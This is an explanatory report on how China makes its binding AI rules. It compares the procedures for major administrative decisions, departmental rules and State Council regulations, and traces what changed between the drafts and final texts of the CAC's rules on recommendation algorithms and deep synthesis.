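# China's procedures for major administrative decisions and the making of its AI rules

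## How does China make binding rules on AI, and who makes them?

Under Chinese law and Communist Party policy, a government body making a major decision should first let the public take part, have specialists review the plan, assess its risks, have lawyers check that it is legal, and discuss it collectively. In 2019 the State Council, China's central government, set out these steps in the Interim Regulations on Procedures for Major Administrative Decisions (the Major Decisions Regulation). That regulation binds local governments and does not cover government lawmaking, so national AI rules follow similar steps under other legal texts.

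China has issued binding rules on AI since 2021. The three main ones cover the algorithms that choose what people see online, deepfakes and other synthetic media, and generative AI services such as chatbots. For each, the regulator published a draft, took comments for about a month and later issued a final text. But an agency can carry out every required step and still issue exactly the rule it had in mind at the start, so the main question in this report is whether the steps change what China's AI rules contain.

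### The ranks of legal text

A Chinese legal text's rank depends on which body issues it. Laws rank just below the constitution. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, or its Standing Committee passes them, and the President signs the order that puts them into effect. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out the full ranking. It reserves certain subjects for laws, including crimes and their punishments, restrictions on personal freedom and the basic civil system, so a ministry cannot create a new AI crime.

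Administrative regulations are one step down. The State Council issues them, and the Premier signs them. Departmental rules come next and are issued by one or more central ministries or agencies. A meeting of the ministry's leadership decides on the text, and the head of the ministry signs it. Normative documents rank below these and are official papers that agencies produce under looser procedures.

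A rule's title often doesn't show its legal rank. According to the Library of Congress's guide to Chinese administrative regulations, both the State Council and the ministries use the titles "provisions" (*guiding*) and "measures" (*banfa*), and only the title "regulation" (*tiaoli*) is barred to ministries. The main AI rules are two sets of provisions and one set of measures. All three are departmental rules, though English-language writing often calls them "regulations".

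This rank limits what the text can do. Under the Legislation Law, a ministry may not use a departmental rule to reduce the rights of citizens and companies, add to their duties or enlarge its own powers, unless a law or a State Council text gives it grounds. *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定* (2017), a State Council decision, added the same limit to the Rules Procedure, the State Council's regulation on how ministries make departmental rules. The limit therefore applied to all three AI rules. Each opens by listing the laws it is based on, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

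The State Council is the main supervisor of departmental rules. Ministries must report each new rule to it within 30 days, and it can change or annul a rule that it finds inappropriate. Under the Legislation Law, violating statutory procedure is also a ground for changing or annulling a text. On paper, an agency therefore puts its rule at risk if it skips a required step, but not if it completes the step and ignores the views it receives.

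China has governed AI mainly through rules of this third rank, partly because they are faster to make. A bill before the Standing Committee normally goes through three rounds of deliberation, whereas a departmental rule needs a decision inside the agency and the signatures of the agencies concerned. Existing laws on data and cybersecurity also gave regulators a legal basis to act without waiting for a new law. A law on AI was planned, but other bills were ahead of it. In its list of drafting projects for 2023, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位*, the State Council named 17 bills for submission to the Standing Committee and put the AI bill in a longer list of bills still in preparation.

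In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2023) argues that making a series of narrow rules also lets officials build up know-how and reuse their tools. For example, the rule on recommendation algorithms created the algorithm registry, a government database in which companies file details of their systems, and the two later rules required companies to file there too.

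### The Cyberspace Administration of China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led the drafting of all three rules. Brussee (2026), in *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance*, describes it as functionally a Party institution, controlled by the Party's Central Propaganda Department, that also has a state "nameplate". Its Party identity appears to give it political authority over the ministries. It issues and enforces rules under its state name, and it follows administrative law when it acts as a regulator.

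The web page where the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) posted its *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) uses both of the agency's names. The page title names the Party office, the Office of the Central Cybersecurity and Informatization Commission. The order on the page comes from the State Internet Information Office, a literal translation of the CAC's state name.

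This arrangement makes it harder to follow a rule from draft to final text. The CAC has no public *bianzhi*, the official inventory of a Chinese organ's responsibilities and internal structure, so outsiders have to infer much of how a draft moves through it. The CAC also seeks public comment only on documents it issues under its state name. Brussee, who collected the agency's documents from 2014 to the end of 2023, found none issued under its Party name that had gone out for comment.

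The Party can decide that there will be rules before the public consultation begins, as it did for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In December 2020 its Central Committee issued an outline for building a "rule-of-law-based society", which according to Sheehan was the first Party policy document to call specifically for measures on both subjects. Draft rules on each followed within 14 months.

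Scholars disagree about how far the CAC can impose its will on the rest of the government. Some say it dominates internet policy in single-minded pursuit of security, citing the drafting of the Cybersecurity Law, when it overrode conflicting interests elsewhere in the bureaucracy. Others doubt that its status has ended the old bureaucratic rivalries. For example, it has competed with the Ministry of Public Security for authority over online content and data.

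Legally, the CAC can make departmental rules only within the scope that higher authorities have given it. Where a subject clearly extends into another agency's field, the CAC must either issue the rule jointly with that agency or go through the State Council for an administrative regulation. The Legislation Law offers the same two routes for any matter that falls to two or more departments. All departmental rules have equal authority, so a CAC rule could not override one from the industry ministry, and the State Council would have to settle any conflict. But as Brussee notes, where the division of labour is still unclear, nothing technically stops the CAC from writing rules that in effect widen its own remit.

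Co-issuing agencies sign a rule together with the CAC and help enforce it. Under the rule on recommendation algorithms, the CAC coordinates while the telecoms, police and market regulators each supervise companies within their own fields. The agencies' role makes the effect of public comment harder to judge, because a ministry, rather than a public commenter, may have prompted a change between the draft and final text.

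### The three main rules

**Recommendation algorithms.** The Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021) covers online services in mainland China that use algorithms to generate, personalise, rank or filter information, or to make scheduling decisions. Sheehan traces the rule to a Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance's news and media apps, where algorithms rather than editors decided what each user saw. The Party regarded this as a threat to its control of public debate. As the rule developed, it was expanded to address other grievances, notably the working conditions of food delivery couriers and unfair pricing. Platforms must promote "mainstream values", let users switch off personalised recommendations, protect the pay and rest of workers scheduled by an algorithm, and refrain from using customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Companies whose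 services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file with the algorithm registry within ten working days of launch and assess the security of their own service.

**Deep synthesis** is the Chinese regulatory term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound or video. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022) requires providers to check users' real identities, to put a conspicuous label on synthetic content that could mislead the public, and to prompt anyone who edits a person's face or voice to get that person's consent. Deepfakes were the main worry, and the CAC wrote in an explanation attached to its draft that criminals were using the technology to spread illegal content, damage reputations and impersonate people for fraud. Before that reason, it listed carrying out the decisions of the Party leadership, including the 2020 outline.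 DigiChina's *Translation* (2022) reproduces the explanation in Chinese.

**Generative AI.** OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the heads of the issuing agencies had signed the deep synthesis rule. The rule's text already covered most generative AI, but officials at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) judged it insufficient because its drafters had deepfakes in mind, not chatbots that answer any question. The CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) applies to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, and it exempts research and internal use. Providers must use training data and base models from lawful sources, and when they find illegal output they must stop it, correct the model and report it. They must label output as the deep synthesis rule requires, and services with influence over public opinion must file under the algorithm rule.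 The final text is much less restrictive than the draft, and its first article lists the healthy development of generative AI before national security.

### When each step took place

Writers on these rules often date the same text differently, usually because one uses the day it was signed and another the day it was published. The table lists the two dates separately.

| | Recommendation algorithms | Deep synthesis | Generative AI |
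|---|---|---|---|
| Comment draft | 27 August 2021 | 28 January 2022 | 11 April 2023 |
| Comments closed | 26 September 2021 | 28 February 2022 | 10 May 2023 |
| Adoption by the CAC | 16 November 2021 | 3 November 2022 | 23 May 2023 |
| Signature | 31 December 2021 | 25 November 2022 | 10 July 2023 |
| Publication | 4 January 2022 | 11 December 2022 | 13 July 2023 |
| Entry into force | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
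| Issuing agencies | CAC; State Administration for Market Regulation; Ministries of Public Security and of Industry and Information Technology | CAC; Ministries of Public Security and of Industry and Information Technology | CAC; National Development and Reform Commission; Ministries of Education, Science and Technology, Industry and Information Technology, and Public Security; National Radio and Television Administration |

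The official order at the head of each rule gives the dates of adoption, signature and entry into force. The publication date is the day the CAC posted the text on its website, and Brussee uses the same dates. The closing dates of the comment periods come from DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) for the algorithm draft, JURIST's *China prepares to crack down on deepfakes* (2022) for the deep synthesis draft, and Cao's *China invites public opinion on generative AI draft regulation* (2023) for the generative AI draft.

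The adoption date in each order is the date of a meeting at the CAC, and it marks the end of the CAC's own deliberation. Each order also records that the co-issuing agencies agreed, but not when, so they may have agreed before or after that meeting. The signatures came 45 days after the meeting for the algorithm rule, 22 days after for the deep synthesis rule and 48 days after for the generative AI rule.

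The gap between the close of comments and the CAC's meeting varies far more. It was 51 days for recommendation algorithms, 248 for deep synthesis, and 13 for generative AI, the rule that changed most visibly after its draft. Either the CAC read the comments and rewrote the generative AI text within those 13 days, or some of the rewriting happened before the comment period ended or after the meeting, when the other six agencies had not yet signed. The official dates are consistent with each of these possibilities.

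## What must happen before a major administrative decision, and does this bind AI rules?

In October 2014 the Party's Central Committee held a full meeting, the Fourth Plenum, on governing by law. In the document it adopted there, it named five steps that should become legally required before any major administrative decision: public participation, expert review, risk assessment, legality review and collective discussion. In separate passages on writing laws and rules, it called for better procedures for making regulations and departmental rules, and for a way to tell the public what became of its comments on drafts.

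The State Council put the two sets of instructions into different legal texts. In December 2017 it revised its procedures for making administrative regulations and departmental rules. The five steps came later, in the Major Decisions Regulation, which it issued on 20 April 2019 and which took effect that September. China's AI rules fall under the lawmaking procedures. It is still useful to compare them with the five steps, because the procedure that binds the CAC lacks some of the steps and has weaker versions of others.

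### The five steps

Under the Major Decisions Regulation, a proposal can come from a government's own leaders, its departments, a lower-level government, delegates to the local people's congress or a citizen who writes in. If the government takes the proposal up, it names a drafting unit to negotiate with the other departments concerned and write the draft. Where opinion is sharply divided, the unit may offer two or more versions. If the departments can't agree, the unit must report the dispute and each side's position to the government.

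**Public participation.** The drafting unit must consult the public on every major decision, except those that the law keeps from publication, but it can choose how. The options include publishing a draft for comment, meetings, hearings, site visits, questionnaires and opinion polls, so a city can meet the duty without releasing a draft. If the unit invites comments from the general public, it must publish an explanation with the draft and normally allow at least 30 days. It can shorten the period for urgency or similar reasons if it says why. *Public participation stressed in administrative regulation* (Yang, 2019) quotes a deputy justice minister as saying that the period "shall not be less than 30 days", which is stricter than the text.

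Where a decision affects a particular group, the drafting unit must also talk to that group's representatives and to relevant organisations. Hearings are optional, even when the decision directly affects people's interests. If the government chooses the hearing participants, it must make sure every side is represented. All participants must receive the papers seven days before the hearing, where they can question officials and argue with one another. Afterwards, the drafting unit must study the comments received by any route and adopt those it judges reasonable.

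**Expert review** is mandatory only for specialised or technical decisions. The experts judge whether the proposal is necessary, feasible and sound, and they sign any written opinions. They are supposed to work independently. The drafting unit may not pick anyone with a direct interest in the decision, and it should include experts who disagree with one another. Each province must keep a pool of experts, which cities and counties without their own pool can use.

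**Risk assessment** is mandatory if carrying out the decision could harm social stability, public security or something similar. The assessors must consult the relevant departments and write a report that identifies the risks, proposes ways to prevent them and includes a contingency plan. The government can hire an outside organisation to do this. Tracking public opinion is listed first among the methods assessors may use, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of protest at least as much as technical failure. If the government concludes that it could not control the risks, it may go ahead only after changing the draft or taking other measures to bring them under control.

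**Legality review** is mandatory for every draft. Government lawyers check whether the decision is within the government's powers, whether the drafting unit followed the required procedure and whether the content is consistent with law and national policy. They should normally have at least seven working days. A draft that has not passed this review cannot go to the government for discussion, and consulting others about it is not a substitute. The one exception is for an experimental reform on which the state has no clear rules yet, where the drafting unit can send the draft forward with a statement of the legal risks.

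**Collective discussion** takes place at an executive or full meeting of the government. The head of government must speak last, which presumably makes it easier for others to disagree. The head then decides and can overrule the majority, but must give the meeting reasons. The minutes must record dissent. This gives officials some reason to speak up, because those who opposed a decision that later goes badly wrong face reduced liability or none. The government must also report to the Party committee at its own level before issuing the decision.

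For that meeting, the drafting unit must supply the legality opinion, any risk assessment and an account of how it dealt with comments from the public and experts. When a decision is of wide public concern, or is specialised or technical, the government must later tell the public how it used their comments and the experts' opinions.

Officials who skip a step can face personal liability. The government one level up orders the offending government to correct the breach, and the head of the offending government and the other people responsible are held liable. If the breach leads to a serious error, their liability lasts for life. Drafting units that neglect or fake a step are accountable to their own government. Experts who break the rules can face public criticism and, in serious cases, lose the right to work on such decisions. But no article of the Major Decisions Regulation voids a decision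 because the government skipped a step.

### Why the regulation does not cover the CAC's rules

Article 2 of the Major Decisions Regulation limits it to local governments at county level and above. Article 3 excludes government lawmaking, emergency responses, and fiscal, monetary and other macroeconomic policy. The regulation therefore does not cover the CAC's departmental rules, both because the CAC is a central body and because making a departmental rule is government lawmaking. The lawmaking exclusion also applies to local governments, so if a city with rulemaking powers issued its own binding rule on AI, it too would follow the Rules Procedure.

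Press coverage could easily lead a reader to think the regulation covers Beijing's ministries. Yang, writing for the state-run China Daily, for example, described it as covering major decisions "made by the government at different levels".

Article 43 directs State Council departments, which are central agencies, to draw up their own procedures for major decisions "by reference to" the regulation, meaning with the regulation as a model. These procedures could cover a ministry's plans or large projects. But a ministry that followed the model closely would exclude lawmaking, as the regulation does.

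The regulation does cover some AI policy, such as the "AI+" development plan for 2026–2030 in Chongqing, a municipality in south-west China. Local governments may publish a list of the decisions they regard as major, once the Party committee at their level has agreed to it. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市人民政府办公厅关于印发《2026年度重庆市人民政府重大行政决策事项目录》的通知* (2026) lists 24 decisions, and the AI+ plan is the fourth. The municipal Development and Reform Commission was to draft the plan, for a decision in the second quarter.

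A five-year development plan fits the regulation's category of important economic and social plans. The commission therefore had to consult the public, and the plan had to pass legality review and go to a meeting of the city government. An AI plan almost certainly also counts as technical, so the city should have had experts review it and publicly explained how it used the comments. Formally, a Chongqing resident who comments on the city's plan to promote AI therefore has a stronger claim to an explanation than a company that comments on a national AI rule it must obey.

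### What the CAC has to do instead

Article 2 of the Legislation Law, which the National People's Congress last amended in 2023, requires agencies to follow that law when they make, revise or repeal departmental rules. The Rules Procedure sets out the detailed steps, starting with an annual plan. Each agency's legal office assesses proposals for new rules and prepares the plan, which the agency must publish. The agency can add a rule during the year if it justifies the addition, so it can respond to a new product without waiting for the next plan.

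The agency must then publish the draft and an explanation of it, normally for at least 30 days. This duty is stricter for the CAC than for a city government, which can choose another form of consultation. The agency can withhold a draft that the law requires it to keep secret. The word "normally" creates a looser exception. The legal scholar Jamie Horsley pointed out in The Regulatory Review's *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* that there are no examples of what would justify a shorter period. An agency that shortens the period also doesn't have to explain why, whereas a local government would.

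Horsley added that foreign businesses had long asked for 60 to 90 days to translate drafts and prepare responses. The CAC stayed close to the minimum for its three main AI rules, giving 31 days for recommendation algorithms, 32 for deep synthesis and 30 for generative AI, counting both the first and last day.

Some rules need more than a comment period. If a draft would change people's interests in a major way, for example by reducing their rights or adding to their duties, the drafting unit must seek expert or other advice and consult widely. The AI rules plainly add duties. The drafting unit must also hold a hearing if the draft involves a major change of interests or serious disagreement, would greatly affect people's rights and duties, is of wide public concern and "needs" a hearing. The Regulatory Review described hearings as required for controversial rules, but the last condition means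 an agency could accept that a rule was controversial and still conclude that it needed no hearing.

An agency that holds a hearing must announce it 30 days ahead, open it to the public and keep a transcript. The drafting unit must then report how it handled the views it heard, and why. It must also describe the main views in comments received by other routes and what it did about them. Both accounts go to the agency's legal office, and neither has to be published.

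In the legality review, the legal office checks the draft against higher law and other rules. It must also judge whether the drafting unit dealt properly with the main opinions from other agencies, organisations and citizens. Someone outside the drafting unit, but in the same agency, should therefore look at how it treated the comments. The legal office may, but need not, shelve or return a draft if the drafters did not seek public comment or failed to consult other departments about a serious dispute. It can also open a second round of public comment.

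Even this separation between drafting and review is not guaranteed, because an agency can have its legal office write the draft. Article 26 then allows the office to send its own draft straight to the leadership meeting. Outsiders can't easily tell how far the CAC kept the two separate for the AI rules.

The Rules Procedure requires the legal office to send the draft, or the main questions it raises, to relevant organisations and experts, but it does not require a separate expert review like the one that binds local governments. For a specialised rule, the agency may also invite experts to help with the drafting, or hand the drafting to experts, a university or a social organisation. The procedure does not bar people with a direct interest in the result from these roles. It also does not require a decision risk assessment, so the CAC can meet every requirement without studying what harm its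 rule might do.

After a leadership meeting decides on the final draft, the legal office revises the text to reflect the meeting's views, and the head of the agency then signs it. The wording of the generative AI rule could therefore lawfully have changed in the 48 days between the CAC's meeting and the signature, but the procedure provides only for changes that follow from the meeting's discussion.

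Under the 2017 revision, agencies must also report major economic and social rules to the Party committee or Party group at their own level. According to The Regulatory Review, this reporting was previously based on convention and an unpublished Party document. Horsley thought the requirement was probably meant more to oversee policy than to interfere with public participation, but was troubled to see the Party's role written into state law.

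### No duty to answer comments

The CAC does not have to tell the public how it used the comments on a draft rule. It also doesn't have to publish the comments, hearing transcripts or outside experts' advice. After the 2017 revision, Horsley wrote in The Regulatory Review that the lack of a duty to explain was "particularly disappointing", because the Party and the State Council had both endorsed giving this feedback. Agencies already prepare an internal account of each draft, so a public version would have taken little extra work.

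The Central Committee had asked for such feedback on draft rules in 2014. The State Council left it out when revising the Rules Procedure in 2017, but required something close to it from local governments in 2019. The legal texts contain no explanation for the difference. One possible reason is that ministries had more say over a procedure that would bind them.

If an agency had to publish the comments it received and its reasons for accepting or rejecting them, readers could connect a change in the final text to a particular objection. Without those records, anyone trying to find out whether public comment changes AI rules must rely mainly on comparing the draft with the final text, which can't separate the influence of commenters from that of other ministries.

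### Who could enforce the procedure?

Article 2 of the Rules Procedure invalidates rules that an agency makes in violation of the procedure. An English translation of the State Council's *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules (Revised in 2017)* (2017) describes such rules as "null and void". Article 9 also invalidates rules that a ministry makes alone on a matter that falls under two or more ministries. This gives the CAC a strong legal reason to collect the signatures of co-issuing agencies.

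Skipping a required step therefore has opposite consequences for local governments and departments. A city's decision can remain in force, while the officials responsible face penalties. A departmental rule is supposed to be invalid, but the Rules Procedure contains no penalties for the officials who made it. It also doesn't distinguish minor errors from serious ones or name a body that would declare a rule invalid.

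In practice, that body would most likely be the State Council. Under Article 35, any citizen, company or state body that thinks a departmental rule conflicts with a law or administrative regulation can suggest in writing that the State Council review it. The Rules Procedure is an administrative regulation, so a complainant could argue that making a rule in breach of it creates such a conflict. The complainant could also cite violation of procedure, which is a ground under the Legislation Law.

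This right is still weak. The complainant can only suggest a review, and Article 35 sets no deadline and requires no reply. The Ministry of Justice, which now serves as the State Council's legal office, would study the suggestion, but the regulator under review appears to outrank it politically.

NPC Observer's *State Council Modernizes Mechanism for Overseeing Local Lawmaking and Administrative Rulemaking* describes a State Council regulation, in force since November 2024, that added grounds for reviewing rules and strengthened the process for correcting them. A successful complaint is now more plausible than when the CAC issued its three main AI rules, but the State Council still controls the outcome.

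China's legislature runs a larger review system, but it would not help someone complaining about an AI rule. Pekingnology's *China's top legislature set to have sweeping power* explains that the system does not cover ministries' rules. According to Xinhua's *China mulls to ensure consistency of laws, regulations with dedicated legislation* (2026), citizens and organisations have sent the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress more than 36,000 suggestions for review since 2012. Its staff have overseen or urged the revision or repeal of more than 27,000 documents. The legislature planned in 2026 to study a law that would bring the separate review systems of the legislature, government, courts and supervisory bodies into one framework. How the law would affect ministries' rules is not yet known.

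The public has even less recourse in court. People cannot sue to have a regulation struck down, as The Regulatory Review notes, and the same is true of departmental rules. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, a person who challenges an individual government action can ask the court to examine the normative document on which it is based, but cannot ask it to examine departmental rules. A company fined under an AI rule could contest the fine but could not have the rule annulled.

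Horsley saw one other possibility, suing an agency for infringing the plaintiff's rights by failing to follow procedure. The revised procedures do not mention such a lawsuit. A court would also have to accept that a requirement like the 30-day comment period is concrete enough to support one, which Horsley considered uncertain.

If an agency skipped the comment period, critics would therefore have a good legal argument but few forums in which to raise it. The CAC did publish drafts of its three main AI rules, so critics could make only weaker complaints, such as that it ignored their comments. No provision requires it to accept any particular comment.

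### The 2026 revision for State Council regulations

On 15 May 2026 Premier Li Qiang signed Decree 838, which revised the State Council's procedure for making administrative regulations, one rank above departmental rules. The revised procedure took effect on 1 July. It does not apply to departmental rules such as the CAC's, as NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council’s Regulation-Making Procedures* (2025) explained when the revision was still a draft. It would apply if the State Council decided to issue its own AI regulation. It also covers, where relevant, State Council agencies' work on draft laws.

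One change is a fast track for regulations that the Party and state urgently need, that the public is eager for, that are limited in scope, and that cause no significant dispute among the parties concerned, according to Xinhua's *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026). The State Council seems to have narrowed the fast track after consultation. In the 2025 draft, as NPC Observer described it, the fast track was for "important" regulations that were urgently needed or eagerly awaited. A broad AI regulation would probably fail the last condition because it would affect so many ministries and companies, but a short regulation on one widely condemned use of AI might qualify.

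It is less clear what the fast track would let drafters skip. A Ministry of Justice official interviewed by Zhang (2026) for the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, spoke of responding rapidly and improving working methods, but did not say that drafters could skip public comment. They may not need a new exemption, because the State Council could already decide not to publish a draft under the 2017 version.

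The other important change is that a department submitting a draft regulation for review must now explain its risk assessment and how it would prevent or respond to the risks. It must also put more effort into assessing the regulation's timing and expected effects. The official told Zhang that drafters should consult companies, industry associations and chambers of commerce as well as citizens and other agencies. The explanation of risks goes to the reviewers, and the official mentioned no duty to publish it. Reviewers may have some power to insist on an adequate explanation, since under the 2025 draft, according to NPC Observer, the Ministry of Justice could shelve or return a text if the supporting material was inadequate.

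The State Council does not appear to have updated the Rules Procedure to match the new procedure. On 5 November 2026 it amended 14 administrative regulations and repealed four, partly to bring them into line with the new procedure and other recent legislation, but the Rules Procedure was on neither list. This is only modest evidence, because much of that exercise concerned local planning and the State Council could revise the Rules Procedure by a separate decree. But the 2017 version remains the latest known text. The CAC would have to explain its risk assessment if it drafted an AI regulation for the State Council today, but not if it drafted a departmental rule on the same subject.

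The table compares the three procedures. Its last column gives the 2017 version of the provisions on publishing drafts, hearings and State Council meetings, because the Ministry of Justice official announced no change to them.

| Step | Major Decisions Regulation: local governments | Rules Procedure: departmental rules, including the CAC's AI rules | Procedure for administrative regulations: State Council |
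|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a draft for comment | Optional; the drafting unit must consult but can choose another method | Mandatory, except for drafts that the law keeps secret | Mandatory, unless the State Council decides otherwise |
| Comment period | Normally at least 30 days; a shorter period needs an explanation | Normally at least 30 days | Normally at least 30 days |
| Hearing | Optional | Mandatory for weighty and widely followed matters that "need" one | Optional |
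| Expert review | Mandatory for specialised or technical decisions | Absent as a separate step; the legal office must consult experts | Experts may help with drafting and assessment |
| Decision risk assessment | Mandatory if the decision could harm social stability, public security or similar interests | Absent | Drafters must explain their assessment and countermeasures |
| Legality review | Mandatory, by government lawyers | Mandatory, by the agency's own legal office | Mandatory, by the Ministry of Justice |
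| Collective discussion | Mandatory; the head of government then decides | Mandatory; the leadership meeting decides | Usual; the State Council can approve simple texts without a meeting |
| Public explanation of how comments were used | Mandatory for decisions that are technical or of wide public concern | Absent | Absent from the 2017 version |

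## What changed between draft and final text in the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes?

Between the draft and the final text of both rules, the CAC eased some duties on companies and gave other ministries a share of enforcement. It kept its controls on content and tightened some of them. Several changes probably came from other agencies or existing law, and no published evidence ties any change to a particular public comment.

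The order of consultation makes it hard to tell whether public comments or other ministries prompted a given change. According to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024), the CAC appears to have followed the same sequence for both rules. It circulated a draft among its own bureaus, then among other ministries, and then published it for comment. After the comment period, it sent a revised version to the ministries again. The ministries could therefore ask for changes both before and after the public's only chance to comment.

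### Recommendation algorithms

The scope of the rule on recommendation algorithms hardly changed. Both versions cover the same kinds of algorithm when they are used to provide information online in mainland China. The text grew from 30 articles to 35, partly because the CAC added articles on news, competition and older users.

The draft left supervision and punishment almost entirely to the CAC and its local offices. The final text also gave both tasks to the telecoms, police and market regulators, so three more regulators could warn or fine a company under the rule.

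The market regulator's arrival probably explains the final text's separate article on competition. The draft already banned using algorithms for "self-preferencing" and "improper competition", but in a long list that also covered fake likes and rigged search results. The new article bars companies from using algorithms to restrict other online services unreasonably, disrupt their normal operation or behave as monopolists. This plainly covers a platform that uses its algorithm to block a rival's service. But the term "self-preferencing" was dropped, so the rule no longer explicitly bans a shopping site from ranking its own goods first. The draft also set its own small fine for violations, whereas the final text refers these cases to other laws and rules, presumably competition law above all.

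Sheehan thinks the market regulator most likely asked for this article, because the regulator was then running a campaign against monopolistic behaviour by China's big platforms. Graham Webster also links the article to that regulator in the summary of changes published with DigiChina's translation of the final text. Both treat the ban as new, although it expanded one in the draft.

The agencies had also agreed on the principle before the comment period ended. The CAC and eight other Party and government bodies, including the market regulator, issued general guidance on algorithms, which Sheehan dates to 17 September 2021. According to *tightening regulations on algorithms to uphold state ideology*, a consultancy's briefing, the guidance was the first to call for a ban on tech companies using algorithms to "hammer their rivals". The CAC could therefore have written the new article even if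 no public comment had raised the subject.

The final text strengthened users' rights in some ways and weakened them in others. In the draft, users who believed that an algorithm had a major influence on their rights could require the company to explain itself and put things right. In the final text, if an algorithm has such an influence, the company must explain and "bear related liability according to the law." The user's belief is no longer enough to trigger the duty, and the explicit right to demand an explanation is gone. The Personal Information Protection Law separately lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that have a major effect on them, which reduces the loss.

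The final text kept the draft's wording on users' option to turn off personalised recommendations, but made it easier to enforce. Under the draft, a company that did not offer this option could be punished only under other laws or rules. The final text allows a fine under the rule itself where no higher law already sets a penalty. Users can still choose or delete the tags a platform uses to describe them, but the final text removed the draft's option to revise them.

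Two other changes mainly helped companies. The draft banned "discriminatory or biased user tags", and platforms that used them risked a fine. The final text does not mention such tags, so a customer would have to rely on the narrower ban on unreasonable price differences, or on another law. The draft also required platforms to break up runs of similar content and make their ranking rules more transparent and understandable. The final text only "encourages" this, and the CAC removed the article from the list of those that carry a fine.

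In DigiChina's translation, the draft already required platforms to protect the rights of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, and to improve the algorithms that set their pay, hours and orders. The final text added specific mentions of pay, rest and holidays. Sheehan describes the protections themselves as another addition to the draft, but their presence in it shows that public anger over the treatment of food delivery workers had influenced the rule before the comment period began.

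Finally, the CAC raised the fines. The draft set them at 5,000 to 30,000 yuan and the final text at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, still a trivial sum for a large platform. The increase probably stems from a State Council decision in November 2021, the month the CAC adopted the rule, to raise the usual cap on fines in departmental rules from 30,000 to 100,000 yuan.

The table lists smaller changes to the algorithm rule.

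| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Updating a registry filing | Within 5 working days of a change | Within 10 working days |
| Cancelling a filing when a service closes | At least 30 working days before closing | Within 20 working days after closing |
| Keeping service logs | At least six months | As the law requires, with no period stated |
| Telling users how the algorithm works | "Operational mechanisms" | "Main operational mechanisms" |
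| Older users | No provision | Services must meet their needs and help protect them from fraud |
| Internal company systems | No mention of ethics or fraud | Ethics reviews and measures against telecom and online fraud |
| Reports of violations | Companies must accept complaints | People can also complain to regulators, which must deal with the complaint |

Most of the changes to filing and record-keeping made compliance a little easier. A company closing a service, for example, no longer had to notify the registry more than a month in advance.

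### Deep synthesis

The deep synthesis rule has 25 articles in both versions, but the CAC changed several of the main duties, most importantly the labeling requirement. The draft required a prominent label on the output of a long list of services, including chatbots, voice cloning, face swapping and virtual scenes. The final text, as translated in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), requires one only where the service "might cause confusion or mislead the public".

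This gave companies room for judgement. A company whose app turned photographs into obvious cartoons could argue that nobody would be misled, and leave off the visible label. It would still have to offer users a way to add one and, as in the draft, put an unobtrusive mark in everything made with the service. The CAC also relaxed the rules on where labels should go. For synthetic audio, for example, the draft called for a spoken notice or something similar, while the final text requires only a label in a "reasonable position or location".

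The second major change concerned companies that supply the technology to others. The draft counted them as service providers, with all of a provider's duties. A firm that licensed a voice-cloning model to someone else's app would have had to check the identity of the app's users and review what they typed and produced. The final text puts such firms in a separate category of "technical supporters". They must protect training data, review their algorithms and assess the security of tools that edit faces or voices, but only the provider must check identities and review content.

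The CAC also limited who must file with the algorithm registry. The draft applied the duty to all deep synthesis providers. The final text applied it only to those whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people, with a parallel duty for technical supporters. This may have been more of a clarification than a concession, because the draft required providers to file under the algorithm rule, which already had the same limit.

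One change went against companies. The draft required providers offering "significant editing functions" for faces or voices to prompt users to get the consent of the person being edited. The final text drops "significant". The provider of an app that only lightly retouched faces could have argued that the draft's requirement didn't apply, but that would be harder to argue under the final text. The change slightly widens protection for people whose faces or voices are edited, though it still depends on users actually asking for consent.

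On penalties, the CAC did the opposite of what it had done in the algorithm rule. The draft deep synthesis rule set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no higher law applied, and required offenders to suspend the business concerned until they had corrected the problem. The final text sets no fines of its own. Violations are punished under existing laws and administrative regulations, more heavily if the consequences are serious. But the final text lets regulators ask a company to suspend updates, new registrations or other services if they find a large information security risk.

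Even with the fines removed, a company that ignored unlabelled deepfakes on its platform could still face a fine under the earlier algorithm rule. That rule also covers algorithms that generate content, and it requires companies that find unlabelled synthetic content to label it before spreading it further. Breaking that requirement can bring a fine of up to 100,000 yuan.

The table lists smaller changes to the deep synthesis rule.

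| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who can count as a provider | Organisations | Organisations and individuals |
| Security assessment of face and voice tools | The provider does its own | The company does its own or hires a professional body |
| Tracing synthetic content | The provider must be able to identify and trace it | The provider must mark it and keep logs |
| Missing or altered labels | The provider must stop spreading content that lacks a required label | Nobody may remove, alter or hide a label |
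| Identity checks | No method stated | Examples include phone and identity card numbers |
| Internal company systems | Include protection of minors and staff training | These two dropped; ethics reviews, fraud prevention and emergency response added |

### Content control

The provisions closest to the Party's original concerns changed very little. Both versions of the algorithm rule require companies, in identical Chinese wording, to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy". Companies must also display approved content prominently on home pages, trending lists and pop-up windows. Services that can influence public opinion still have to file with the registry and undergo a security assessment.

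The final rules on deep synthesis also require providers to keep to the "correct political direction", stop unverified users from publishing, review both what users put in and what comes out, and have a system for refuting rumours. These duties stayed in the text despite any objections during the comment period.

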